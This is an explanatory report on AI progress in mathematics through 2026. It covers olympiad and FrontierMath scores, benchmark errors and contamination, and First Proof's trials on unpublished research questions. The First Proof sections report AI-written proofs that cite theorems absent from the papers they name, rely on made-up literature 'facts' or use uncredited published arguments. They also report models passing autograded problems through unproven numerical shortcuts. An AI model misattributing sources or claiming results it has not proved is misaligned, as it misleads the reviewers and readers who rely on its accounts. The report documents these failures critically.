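# Have AI models reached the level of expert mathematicians? The evidence and how far it can be trusted

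## What mathematicians do and what "expert level" can mean

Language models, which are AI programs that generate text, have become much better at mathematics since 2024. They began with school competition problems, moved on to small research questions, and in 2026 settled problems that specialists had worked on for decades. Most of this work comes from OpenAI (maker of the GPT models), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). Whether their models now match expert mathematicians depends on both the evidence and what the comparison means, since an expert does several different things and a model can be very good at one of them and poor at another.

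### Conjectures, theorems and proofs

A *conjecture* is a precise statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. From 1859 until November 2026, the most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, divisible only by 1 and themselves). Primes become rarer at a predictable average rate. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains the hypothesis as the claim that the actual primes always stay close to that average pattern.

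A *proof* is a chain of logical steps from accepted assumptions to a statement, and a *theorem* is a statement that has a proof. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes has a short one. If you multiply the primes on any finite list together and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. The primes that do divide the result are therefore missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime.

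A *counterexample* is one specific object that shows a general statement to be false. For example, the number 40 is a counterexample to the statement that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

An *open problem* is a precisely stated question with no known answer in the literature. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives an example that was still open in November 2026, the Jacobian conjecture in two dimensions. It concerns whether a rule that turns one pair of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication must be reversible if it stretches area by the same nonzero factor at every point. An open problem can also have an unexpected answer. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind hundreds of problems, asked how many pairs among n points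 in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Physics World gives his conjectured limit as n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, which grows only a little faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than this limit allows.

### How a proof becomes accepted

Most published proofs are not complete in a logician's sense. Mathematicians leave gaps, rely on background that their readers share, and often make small mistakes, as De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Acceptance is therefore partly a social process. The author circulates a paper, the few people who know the area read it, and a journal asks unpaid referees to review it. Checking a major result usually takes months. Journals judge separately whether the mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting, according to Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician and former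 journal editor quoted in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. Mathematicians cannot recheck every result they build on, so they rely on people they know and journals they trust.

After that, other people have to use the result. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, describes five stages in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone writes it up so that others can follow, the community digests and accepts it, and finally it enters the standard theory of the subject, often with a better proof than the original. Tao considers the final stage the slowest and most valuable.

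All of this starts from a problem somebody has already posed. Liu describes research as starting earlier, with noticing a pattern and proposing a conjecture to explain it, and continuing after the proof with understanding why it works, teaching it and applying it elsewhere.

### Models, agents and Lean

A large language model generates text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, adds one token chosen according to those probabilities, and repeats. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. To get a *reasoning model*, they train it further on problems that take several steps, so that it writes out lengthy working before its answer and can revisit a step that failed.

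An *agent* is a model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as code or search. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the programs and searches the model requests and returns the results to it. A harness can also run many copies of a model at once. Axios reported in *AI is changing math* that when Claude worked on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and produced 31 million tokens. The harness can determine whether a model solves a problem. Liu describes an algebra problem on which GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while GPT-5.5 inside an agent called Rethlas found a correct one in 44 minutes. In Rethlas, one agent writes a proof and another, which has not seen the first one's working, checks it. This repeats until the checker finds no errors or gaps. Liu picked this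 case from the group's own work, so it does not measure how often a harness helps, but it does show that a model's results on its own may not indicate what an agent built on it can do.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, accepts or rejects each proof, and everything else relies on it. People writing proofs in Lean build on *Mathlib*, a large library of human-reviewed definitions and theorems, which according to Liu covers much of an undergraduate degree and a good deal of graduate material. A *computer-checked proof* is one that the kernel, or another proof checker, has accepted in full. Translating an ordinary written proof into Lean used to take people a lot of work. AI now does some of this translation, which is called *autoformalization*. The computer checks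 the proof against the *formal statement*, the theorem as written in Lean, so someone still has to make sure that this statement matches the theorem in words. Lean also doesn't measure whether a theorem is interesting, and will certify 17 + 18 = 35, to use Kontorovich's example.

### Five meanings of "expert level"

Tao states the claim that AI can do research mathematics this way: *some* tools, at *some* expense, with *some* human supervision, can do *some* tasks in *some* fields, with *some* success rate and *some* level of quality. People who disagree about "expert level" have often specified these terms differently. Five versions of the claim come up repeatedly.

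The easiest kind of "expert level" to measure is matching experts on tests. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of grading, which lets people compare models. Competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world contest for school students, serve the same purpose. But a competition has a known syllabus, a large archive of past problems and a guarantee, which research lacks, that every question has a solution. Liu adds that a technique that solved one research problem often fails on the next, that a single wrong step can waste all the work built on it, and that it is hard to tell whether partial progress is worth anything.

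A more demanding version of "expert level" is the ability to answer new research questions that experts can answer. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, collects questions from its contributors' own research. The contributors know the answers but have never posted them online, so a model cannot simply recall them. The model still gets some help, because someone has already found a well-posed question and shown that it has a proof of manageable length.

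A model that solves a problem on which experts failed doesn't have that help. Most headlines are about results of this kind, but how much they show depends on how hard the experts had tried. Generations of number theorists have worked on the Riemann hypothesis, but some of the Erdős problems that models solved in January 2026 were, according to Liu, minor questions that could be solved with known methods.

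"Expert level" can also mean doing this work reliably and at comparable cost. Reliability can be measured by the *success rate*, the number of correct solutions divided by the number of problems attempted, which can't be worked out from a single success. Tao complains that most public evidence comes from announced successes, and that the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help are often undisclosed. In the second round of First Proof, seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of four AI systems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. That is cheap compared with a mathematician's time, but the result combines the four systems and doesn't give the success rate of any one of them. OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. Dividing these numbers doesn't give a success rate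 either, because the manuscripts belonged to 372 families of related results and about half were unverified at release.

In its broadest sense, "expert level" means doing the whole job, including choosing questions and explaining answers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) specifies that a system for autonomous discovery should recognize whether a theorem is new, propose its own theorems and definitions, pick out the few that are interesting, and give reasons for the choice. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that mathematics aims to discover significant truths and how they connect, and that proof is only the means of validating them. On that view, a machine could prove every theorem it was given and still not be doing a mathematician's work. Some mathematicians think models have already begun to go further. Andrew Sutherland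 of MIT told Axios that Claude's work in the summer of 2026 showed AI "capable of doing interesting mathematical research", beyond solving specific problems that people give it.

A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the olympiad. The mathematician Daniel Litt, in a comment reproduced by Willison (2025), called that immensely impressive. He also asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not", because contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt was right about what the medals showed, but the proof arrived sixteen months later. It settled a problem that had defeated every expert, and the gap was now between solving a problem and understanding the result. *After the heroes*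 (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and prominent Lean user, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### Four questions to ask of any claim

The evidence that a result is correct can range from a company's announcement to a careful reading by specialists to a computer-checked proof. The kind of evidence matters in practice. Within days of its October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others.

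A correct proof may not be new. GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős problem 397, but the same question was later found in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

An *autonomous result* is one whose mathematical argument came from the model, with people supplying only the question and general instructions. Many results mix human and model work, and bylines don't reliably show how much each contributed. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI signs its recent papers "OpenAI", that Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and that Google DeepMind still names its researchers. David Holmes co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed. He told the magazine that an author used to be the person who had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for mistakes and could answer questions about the work. A model can supply the idea and the text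 without taking responsibility for mistakes or being able to answer questions.

*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarizes Tao's view that AI is already strong at generating proofs and improving quickly at verifying them, while exposition, publication and absorption into the subject still need sustained human work. Tao would consider a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even after a computer has checked it. De Toffoli and Duede go further and make understanding part of the definition, so a computer-checked argument that helps nobody understand the result is not a proof at all. This dispute is about what a proof is for, and it gives no reason to doubt that the theorem is true.

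### Timeline

Most of these dates come from Liu's history.

- January 2024: Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems.
- July 2024: Two more Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- September 2024: OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.
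- November 2024: Epoch AI, a research organization, launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems.
- July 2025: Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six olympiad problems, as Scientific American reported in *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.
- January 2026: GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, some of which already had solutions in the literature.
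- February 2026: First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Expert reviewers accepted about five solutions from OpenAI and six from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent.
- May 2026: An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and nine mathematicians verified the argument.
- June 2026: Mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration, and First Proof released the results of its second round.
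- July 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, found with Claude.
- 1 August 2026: OpenAI released results on ten open problems, all with computer-checked proofs.
- 12 August 2026: Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced twelve missing sizes of Hadamard matrix, a special grid of +1s and −1s. The same day Howlett, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, described Claude's partial progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis.
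- 23 August 2026: Alpöge posted a construction, produced by Claude under his direction, that answers a 1947 question about the six-dimensional sphere. Another mathematician put the proof into Lean, and specialists were still studying it in November.
- September 2026: OpenAI released a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, for a version with an outside force. A dispute followed over credit and over the formal statement.
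- 6 October 2026: OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts.
- 26 October 2026: OpenAI posted three further results.
- 20 November 2026: Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in Lean. The same day he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a Navier–Stokes result that Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes as stronger than OpenAI's.
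- 21 November 2026: Lean's developers and users certified the Riemann proof as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

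## Competitions and benchmark tests

Tests are the best-controlled evidence about AI and mathematics, because failures count as well as successes. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and FrontierMath, a set of questions Epoch AI collected from professional mathematicians, have received most of the attention. By September 2026, models had scored full marks on the IMO and 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

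### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The olympiad has six problems worth seven points each. Contestants, all under 20, get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. They have to write full proofs, which human graders mark.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, but they needed two to three days of computing, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. In 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points out of 42. Both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) reports that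 both were general-purpose reasoning models and that Gemini finished within the contestants' time limit.

The IMO's graders marked Google's proofs, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. Dawn quotes him as saying that the graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". Former olympiad medalists reviewed OpenAI's proofs, according to MWN Lifestyle. About 10% of the human contestants won gold that year, and five of them got full marks.

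Models matched those five a year later. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores after the July 2026 contest in Shanghai. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had full marks, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. Xiaohongshu said in a statement carried by GMA Network that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official judging.

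Because people grade the proofs, these results show that models can write rigorous arguments as well as find answers. But the results compare models with teenagers using school methods, whereas a research problem can depend on theory that takes years to learn or that nobody has developed yet. Comparing models with professionals therefore requires harder questions.

### How Epoch AI built FrontierMath

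FrontierMath began in November 2024 with 300 unpublished problems, which more than 60 mathematicians helped create. A new test was needed because leading models did so well on older ones that their scores were too similar to distinguish them. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of FrontierMath's 300 problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes the difficulty levels. Tier 1 problems are about as hard as difficult undergraduate or olympiad problems, though they may need more advanced tools. Tier 2 is at late graduate level, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems that doctoral students meet early on.

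In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent several weeks on a small research project in their field, then condensed the result into one question.

A program grades the answers in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The model can reason and run Python code, up to a limit of one million tokens. It then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. The model is also asked to explain its reasoning, but the explanation doesn't affect the score. Automatic grading makes testing quick and cheap, but it also means that a model can earn the point without having a proof, which it couldn't do at the olympiad.

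OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it didn't know. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the original 300 problems and could see the questions and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch would withhold. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but the contract didn't stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them. The arrangement became controversial after OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for its o3 model in December 2024. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

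Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a later and more exact account of OpenAI's access. Not counting a few problems Epoch had made public, OpenAI could see all 290 questions in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 questions, with solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20.

### Tier 4 from 5% to 97.6%

When Epoch launched Tier 4 on 11 July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Across all runs of all models, AI had solved three of the problems, and those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. Epoch warned on its page of sample problems that some might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

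Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and eight different problems across both runs. The later scores in this table include those from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | original | about 5% | 量子位 |
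| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.5 | original | 35.4% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.5 | corrected | 72.5% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | corrected | 87.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | corrected | 83.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | corrected | 97.6% | OpenAI |

GPT-5.5's score on FrontierMath doubled because Epoch AI corrected errors in the test. Epoch began an audit after OpenAI noticed more errors than it expected. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 searched for suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked one by one. In May 2026, Epoch reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the audit had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June, the figure had risen to 42%, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Earlier human reviews had suggested about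 5%. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected twelve problems and removed seven, leaving 43, of which two are public.

These corrections could account for nearly all of GPT-5.5's gain. Its score of 35.4% on the original 48 private problems means 17 correct answers. If its original answers to the twelve corrected problems were right but marked wrong, counting those twelve and dropping the seven removed problems raises its score to 29 out of 41, or 71%.

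The errors also made early scores understate what the models could do. A perfect mathematician would have scored only a little above 60% on the original Tier 4, because 19 of its 50 problems were faulty. Errors probably lowered scores in Tiers 1–3 too. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by October 2025 models had solved 57% of FrontierMath at least once, and that Epoch thought they could solve less than 70%. The audit later left 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 unchanged, which is also 57%. The exact match may be a coincidence, but faulty problems probably account for part of what looked like a limit of the models.

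In September 2026 Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated because each problem had been solved by at least one model. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, including the only one that every earlier model had failed. According to 量子位, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to Pantone's own.

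Scores also depend on who runs the test and how. OpenAI's table gives each model's best result at any effort setting. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of 32% for an older model, o3-mini, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better harness, more computing power per question or a different subset of the problems. For Claude Fable 5, the scores are nearly the same, at 88% in Epoch's results and 87.8% in OpenAI's table.

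### How people scored

On 30 March 2025, Epoch held a competition at MIT to measure how well people do on FrontierMath. The roughly forty participants were outstanding undergraduates and people who had or were working towards a doctorate in mathematics. They formed eight teams and had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions. They could use the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI.

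Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the teams solved 19% of the questions on average, with most solving between 13% and 26%. Together, the teams solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model even then, solved 22%, and each question it solved was also solved by at least one team. After adjusting for the mix of difficulty in the full benchmark, Epoch estimated the human level at between 30% and 50%. It doubted this adjustment because the same method gave o4-mini 37%, while the model's measured score on the full benchmark was 19%.

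Current models score far above all of these figures, but the competition is a poor guide to what experts can do. Sixteen of the questions came from the specialist areas of topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and none of the eight teams had an expert in all four. Mathematics is so specialized that a topologist may not know the basic tools of modern number theory, and would need weeks of reading before starting on a hard question in that field. A low score on such questions would mostly reflect the topologist's missing background. Models are trained on text from across mathematics, so a test that covers many fields favors them over any one person.

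The time limit also handicapped the human teams. A team of four or five, splitting the work evenly, had less than an hour of one person's time per question, whereas Epoch estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Some of the 23 questions may also have had wrong official answers, since the competition took place more than a year before the audit. The competition also predates Tier 4, so it provides no human score for the questions on which Astra got 97.6%. For Tier 4, the fairest human comparison is with the problem writers, each of whom solved one problem in their own specialty over several weeks. Astra can answer nearly all of the problems, which no single writer could be expected to do.

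### Contamination, guessing and selection

*Contamination* means that a model has seen the questions or answers before the test, usually in its training data. OpenAI's access makes this a concern, which can be checked using the problems that Epoch withheld. If OpenAI's models had benefited from seeing solutions, they should do worse on the withheld problems. GPT-5.4 Pro scored lower on the withheld problems in Tiers 1–3 (42%, against 52% on the others) but much higher in Tier 4 (55% against 25%). Neither difference was statistically significant, and Tier 4 has only 20 withheld problems, so a modest benefit could go undetected. Two later results are stronger evidence against contamination. Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, although Anthropic has no access to the private problems. Astra missed at most one problem, so it must have solved nearly all of the withheld ones.

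A model can also find part of an answer in published work. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch allows web searches because the problems aren't online and mathematicians look up papers too. That seems reasonable for measuring whether a model can get an answer, but a hard problem may sometimes turn out to test literature search.

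Epoch designed the FrontierMath problems so that a blind guess has less than a 1% chance of being right, typically by asking for a very large number or a complicated object, so luck can't explain the scores. But a model can still work out a few small cases by computer, spot a pattern and assume that it continues. Such a pattern can break down later, as it does for n² + n + 41, which is prime for every n from 0 to 39 but not for 40. If the pattern happens to hold, the model gets the point without proving it. Pantone's comments show that models did take numerical shortcuts, and that at least one problem eventually needed something closer to the intended argument. Olympiad results are less open to this problem because graders read the proofs, but the mathematics is easier, so neither test checks proofs at the level of Tier 4.

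FrontierMath is also limited to problems with a known answer that a program can check in seconds. This excludes questions such as "what is the right definition here?" and questions whose answer is a new theory. But the problems cover most major branches of mathematics, and Epoch fixes them before testing, so a company can't report only the ones its model solved. Adamczewski and Bloom argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that fixed tests in general settle the doubts about attempts, cost and human help that Tao raised over announced successes.

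### What a saturated test can show

A score of 97.6% is strong evidence that a model can answer precise, research-level questions in many fields when an answer exists and fits in a short piece of code. No model could do this in July 2025. This ability is also broader than any individual mathematician's, since few people could answer even a handful of Tier 4 questions outside their own area.

The test can no longer rank the best models. Astra solved all but one of the 41 private problems, so the next model can beat it by at most one problem, or 2.4 percentage points. The test also doesn't measure how models do on problems nobody has solved. Astra solved only two of the 68 open problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. In May 2026 Greg Burnham of Epoch argued that designers of new reasoning tests would have to give up at least one of four things: using only text, keeping tasks short, making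 answers easy to grade, or having human experts outperform the models.

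## Trials on unpublished research questions

First Proof tests models on questions from mathematicians' unpublished research. Models have to write complete proofs, which specialists then read, whereas FrontierMath requires only final answers. The organizers of First Proof have run three rounds of ten questions since February 2026, and in the latest, in October, the best system answered nine correctly.

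### Why the answers are withheld

Models are good at searching the literature and recognizing a known result in different notation, so a model that solves an old problem may have found an existing answer. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore used questions whose answers had never appeared online or in a talk.

The person who found the answer can also help judge an attempt, because they know which step is difficult and how long it took them. A failure is also more informative when the answer is known, because failing to solve an open problem could just mean that the problem is beyond everyone.

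The main drawback is that results on a question are weaker evidence once its answer is published, and Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce a few suitable questions a year. For example, the developers of a harness called Ansatz later tried it on the third round's questions and had a second language model compare its results with the published answers. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), nobody reviewed the proofs in that comparison.

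A model can also get help from published work on a similar question. Richard Schwartz of Brown University set a second-round problem closely related to a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Schwartz had published in 2025. The problem used a different kind of map, so the theorem didn't apply directly. Three systems solved it, all by translating the published proof into the new setting. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew the proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years.

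### The first round

Eleven mathematicians wrote the first paper, and ten of them contributed one question each. The questions came from fields such as algebraic topology, stochastic analysis and numerical linear algebra, and each had a proof of about five pages or less. Most were lemmas, or intermediate steps in a larger work, and many were too minor to publish separately.

The organizers posted encrypted answers online and promised to release them on 13 February 2026, about a week after the questions. Anyone could enter with any model, and the models could search the web. The organizers wanted to find out what AI could do without an expert guiding it. They asked entrants for complete transcripts but didn't enforce any rules about human help. They didn't grade the proofs either, and left mathematicians to discuss them on a message board.

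OpenAI tried all ten questions with an unreleased model that was still in training. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged five of the proofs likely to be correct (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). It had initially thought its proof for problem 2 was also likely to be correct, but changed its mind after comments from the organizers and other mathematicians. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had read them, and picked the best of several attempts. The results were therefore not strictly autonomous, and OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation.

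Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia did about as well, with six accepted solutions in Quanta Magazine's count. Publicly available models did worse. When the organizers gave GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think a single attempt at many of the questions, the models struggled with a lot of them.

Scientific American reported that experts began to question several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the answers came out. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some proofs were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes unclear how much of the work people had done.

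### Stricter rules in the second round

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organizers ran every test themselves. Each system had to use publicly available models and answer all ten questions within 24 hours, with no human input. The known proofs could now be up to eight pages long. In preliminary tests, models linked two candidate questions to existing results, so the organizers dropped them. No model in those tests solved any of the final ten questions. The set was therefore probably harder for AI than a random sample of such questions.

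Two or three referees from a group of thirty specialists graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could rate a solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected, and the top two grades counted as a pass. An error was minor if the referee trusted a mathematician in the field to fix it without a second check. A correct proof passed however badly it was written, and one proof for problem 7 passed even though the referees agreed that it was too poorly written to publish.

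Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed. The table shows the number for each system, along with the results of the third round.

| Round | System | Main model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 |
| Second | UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| Second | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| Second | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| Third | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
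| Third | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| Third | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| Third | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Third | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The referees sometimes disagreed. On problem 8, they debated whether ProofCouncil's solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection. It relied on a "fact" that was presented as a result from the literature but wasn't one. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. On problem 10, one referee placed ChatGPT's solution between major revisions and rejection, while the others asked for major revisions. Neither disagreement affected the number of passes, because major revisions and rejection both count as fails.

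Many failed proofs covered the routine steps in detail and skipped the hardest one. On problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper doesn't contain it. On problem 5, ChatGPT misquoted a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere". Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-specialist would have had trouble finding that error.

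### One problem in outline

Problem 3, set by Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov of ETH Zürich, can be stated using coins. Suppose any number of coins each land heads with probability p and have weights that add up to 1. The coins that land heads have a total weight of p on average. For which values of p is the probability of reaching this average at least p, whatever the weights?

Some values of p are easy to rule out. If p = 0.4 and there are three coins of weight 1/3, at least two must land heads for the total to reach 0.4, and the probability of that is only 0.352. The same three coins rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2, and two coins of weight 1/2 rule out every p between 1/2 and 1. The inequality may well hold for every p up to 1/3, but nobody has proved this.

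ProofCouncil's main tool was a coloring argument, which is simplest for a value such as p = 1/4. If each coin is painted at random in one of four colors, the weights of the four colors add up to 1, so at least one color has a weight of 1/4 or more. All four colors are equally likely to reach that weight, so each does so with probability at least 1/4. A coin is painted a given color, such as red, with probability 1/4, just as it lands heads with probability 1/4, so the total weight of heads also reaches 1/4 with probability at least 1/4. The same argument works with n colors for p = 1/n. ProofCouncil also used a lemma about pairs to prove the inequality for p = 2/n when n is at least 6, which appears to be new.

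Milojević and Sudakov had noticed a connection to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. It says that if n numbers have a nonnegative sum and n is at least 4k, then at least as many groups of k of them have a nonnegative sum as contain any one particular number. Alexey Pokrovskiy had proved a weaker form, which they used to obtain the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil's coloring criterion was a case of this conjecture, but ProofCouncil didn't identify it as one and so missed Pokrovskiy's result.

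All three referees recommended minor revisions. They judged the mathematics correct and new but criticized the missing connection and citations. ProofCouncil's answer and the authors' answer were both partial and covered different values of p, so a pass didn't mean that ProofCouncil had matched the authors' result.

The other three systems failed. ChatGPT and UCLA Moonshot each relied on two lemmas that weren't in the sources they cited, and the referees found a counterexample to one of Moonshot's lemmas. Momus proved the case p = 1/n with a published argument that it didn't credit, then wrongly claimed that only these values and 0 work.

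### The third round

In October 2026 the organizers raised the length limit for known proofs to 12 pages and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, so a wrong proof could now score worse than no answer. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined to answer five questions and got three of the other five right.

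First Proof (2026) reported that each of the ten questions was solved by at least one system. It also reported that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second round. ProofCouncil's gain apparently includes a second-round problem it couldn't attempt because of a server error. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. Humanize, which used Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every solution.

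Extra computing doesn't always help. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), MerLean used GPT-6 Astra but solved fewer problems than Astra did alone. In the second round, UCLA Moonshot cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and gave passing answers to the same five problems. ProofCouncil outperformed its main model in both rounds, although *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the system often got stuck trying to repair one gap in a proof.

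The writing was still weak in October. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative scores for exposition.

### Comparison with a specialist

After the second round, Nature concluded that the AI systems had not matched top mathematicians at solving problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* called them useful but deeply flawed assistants. The nine correct answers in October are a much stronger result, and few if any mathematicians could do as well across ten unrelated fields in a day.

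The results on individual problems give a better comparison between models and specialists working in their own fields. Problem 5 of the second round, about random noise in a heat equation, had taken three mathematicians with complementary skills four to five weeks to solve. For $313, ProofCouncil found a different proof with a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. Problem 6 came from a project on which Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months, and ChatGPT solved it for $11. But no system made substantial progress on problem 4, which Guth had solved in about two weeks while working on it a third of the time. The time a specialist needs to solve a problem is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can solve it.

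These cases show that models can match specialists at proving a well-chosen statement, but the scores don't show how often. Contributors submitted only questions they had already answered, so their own score is automatically 100%, and no other specialists tried the questions under the same conditions. One referee thought that an expert who knew the right papers could have solved problem 1 of the second round in a few hours, although its contributors had taken several days.

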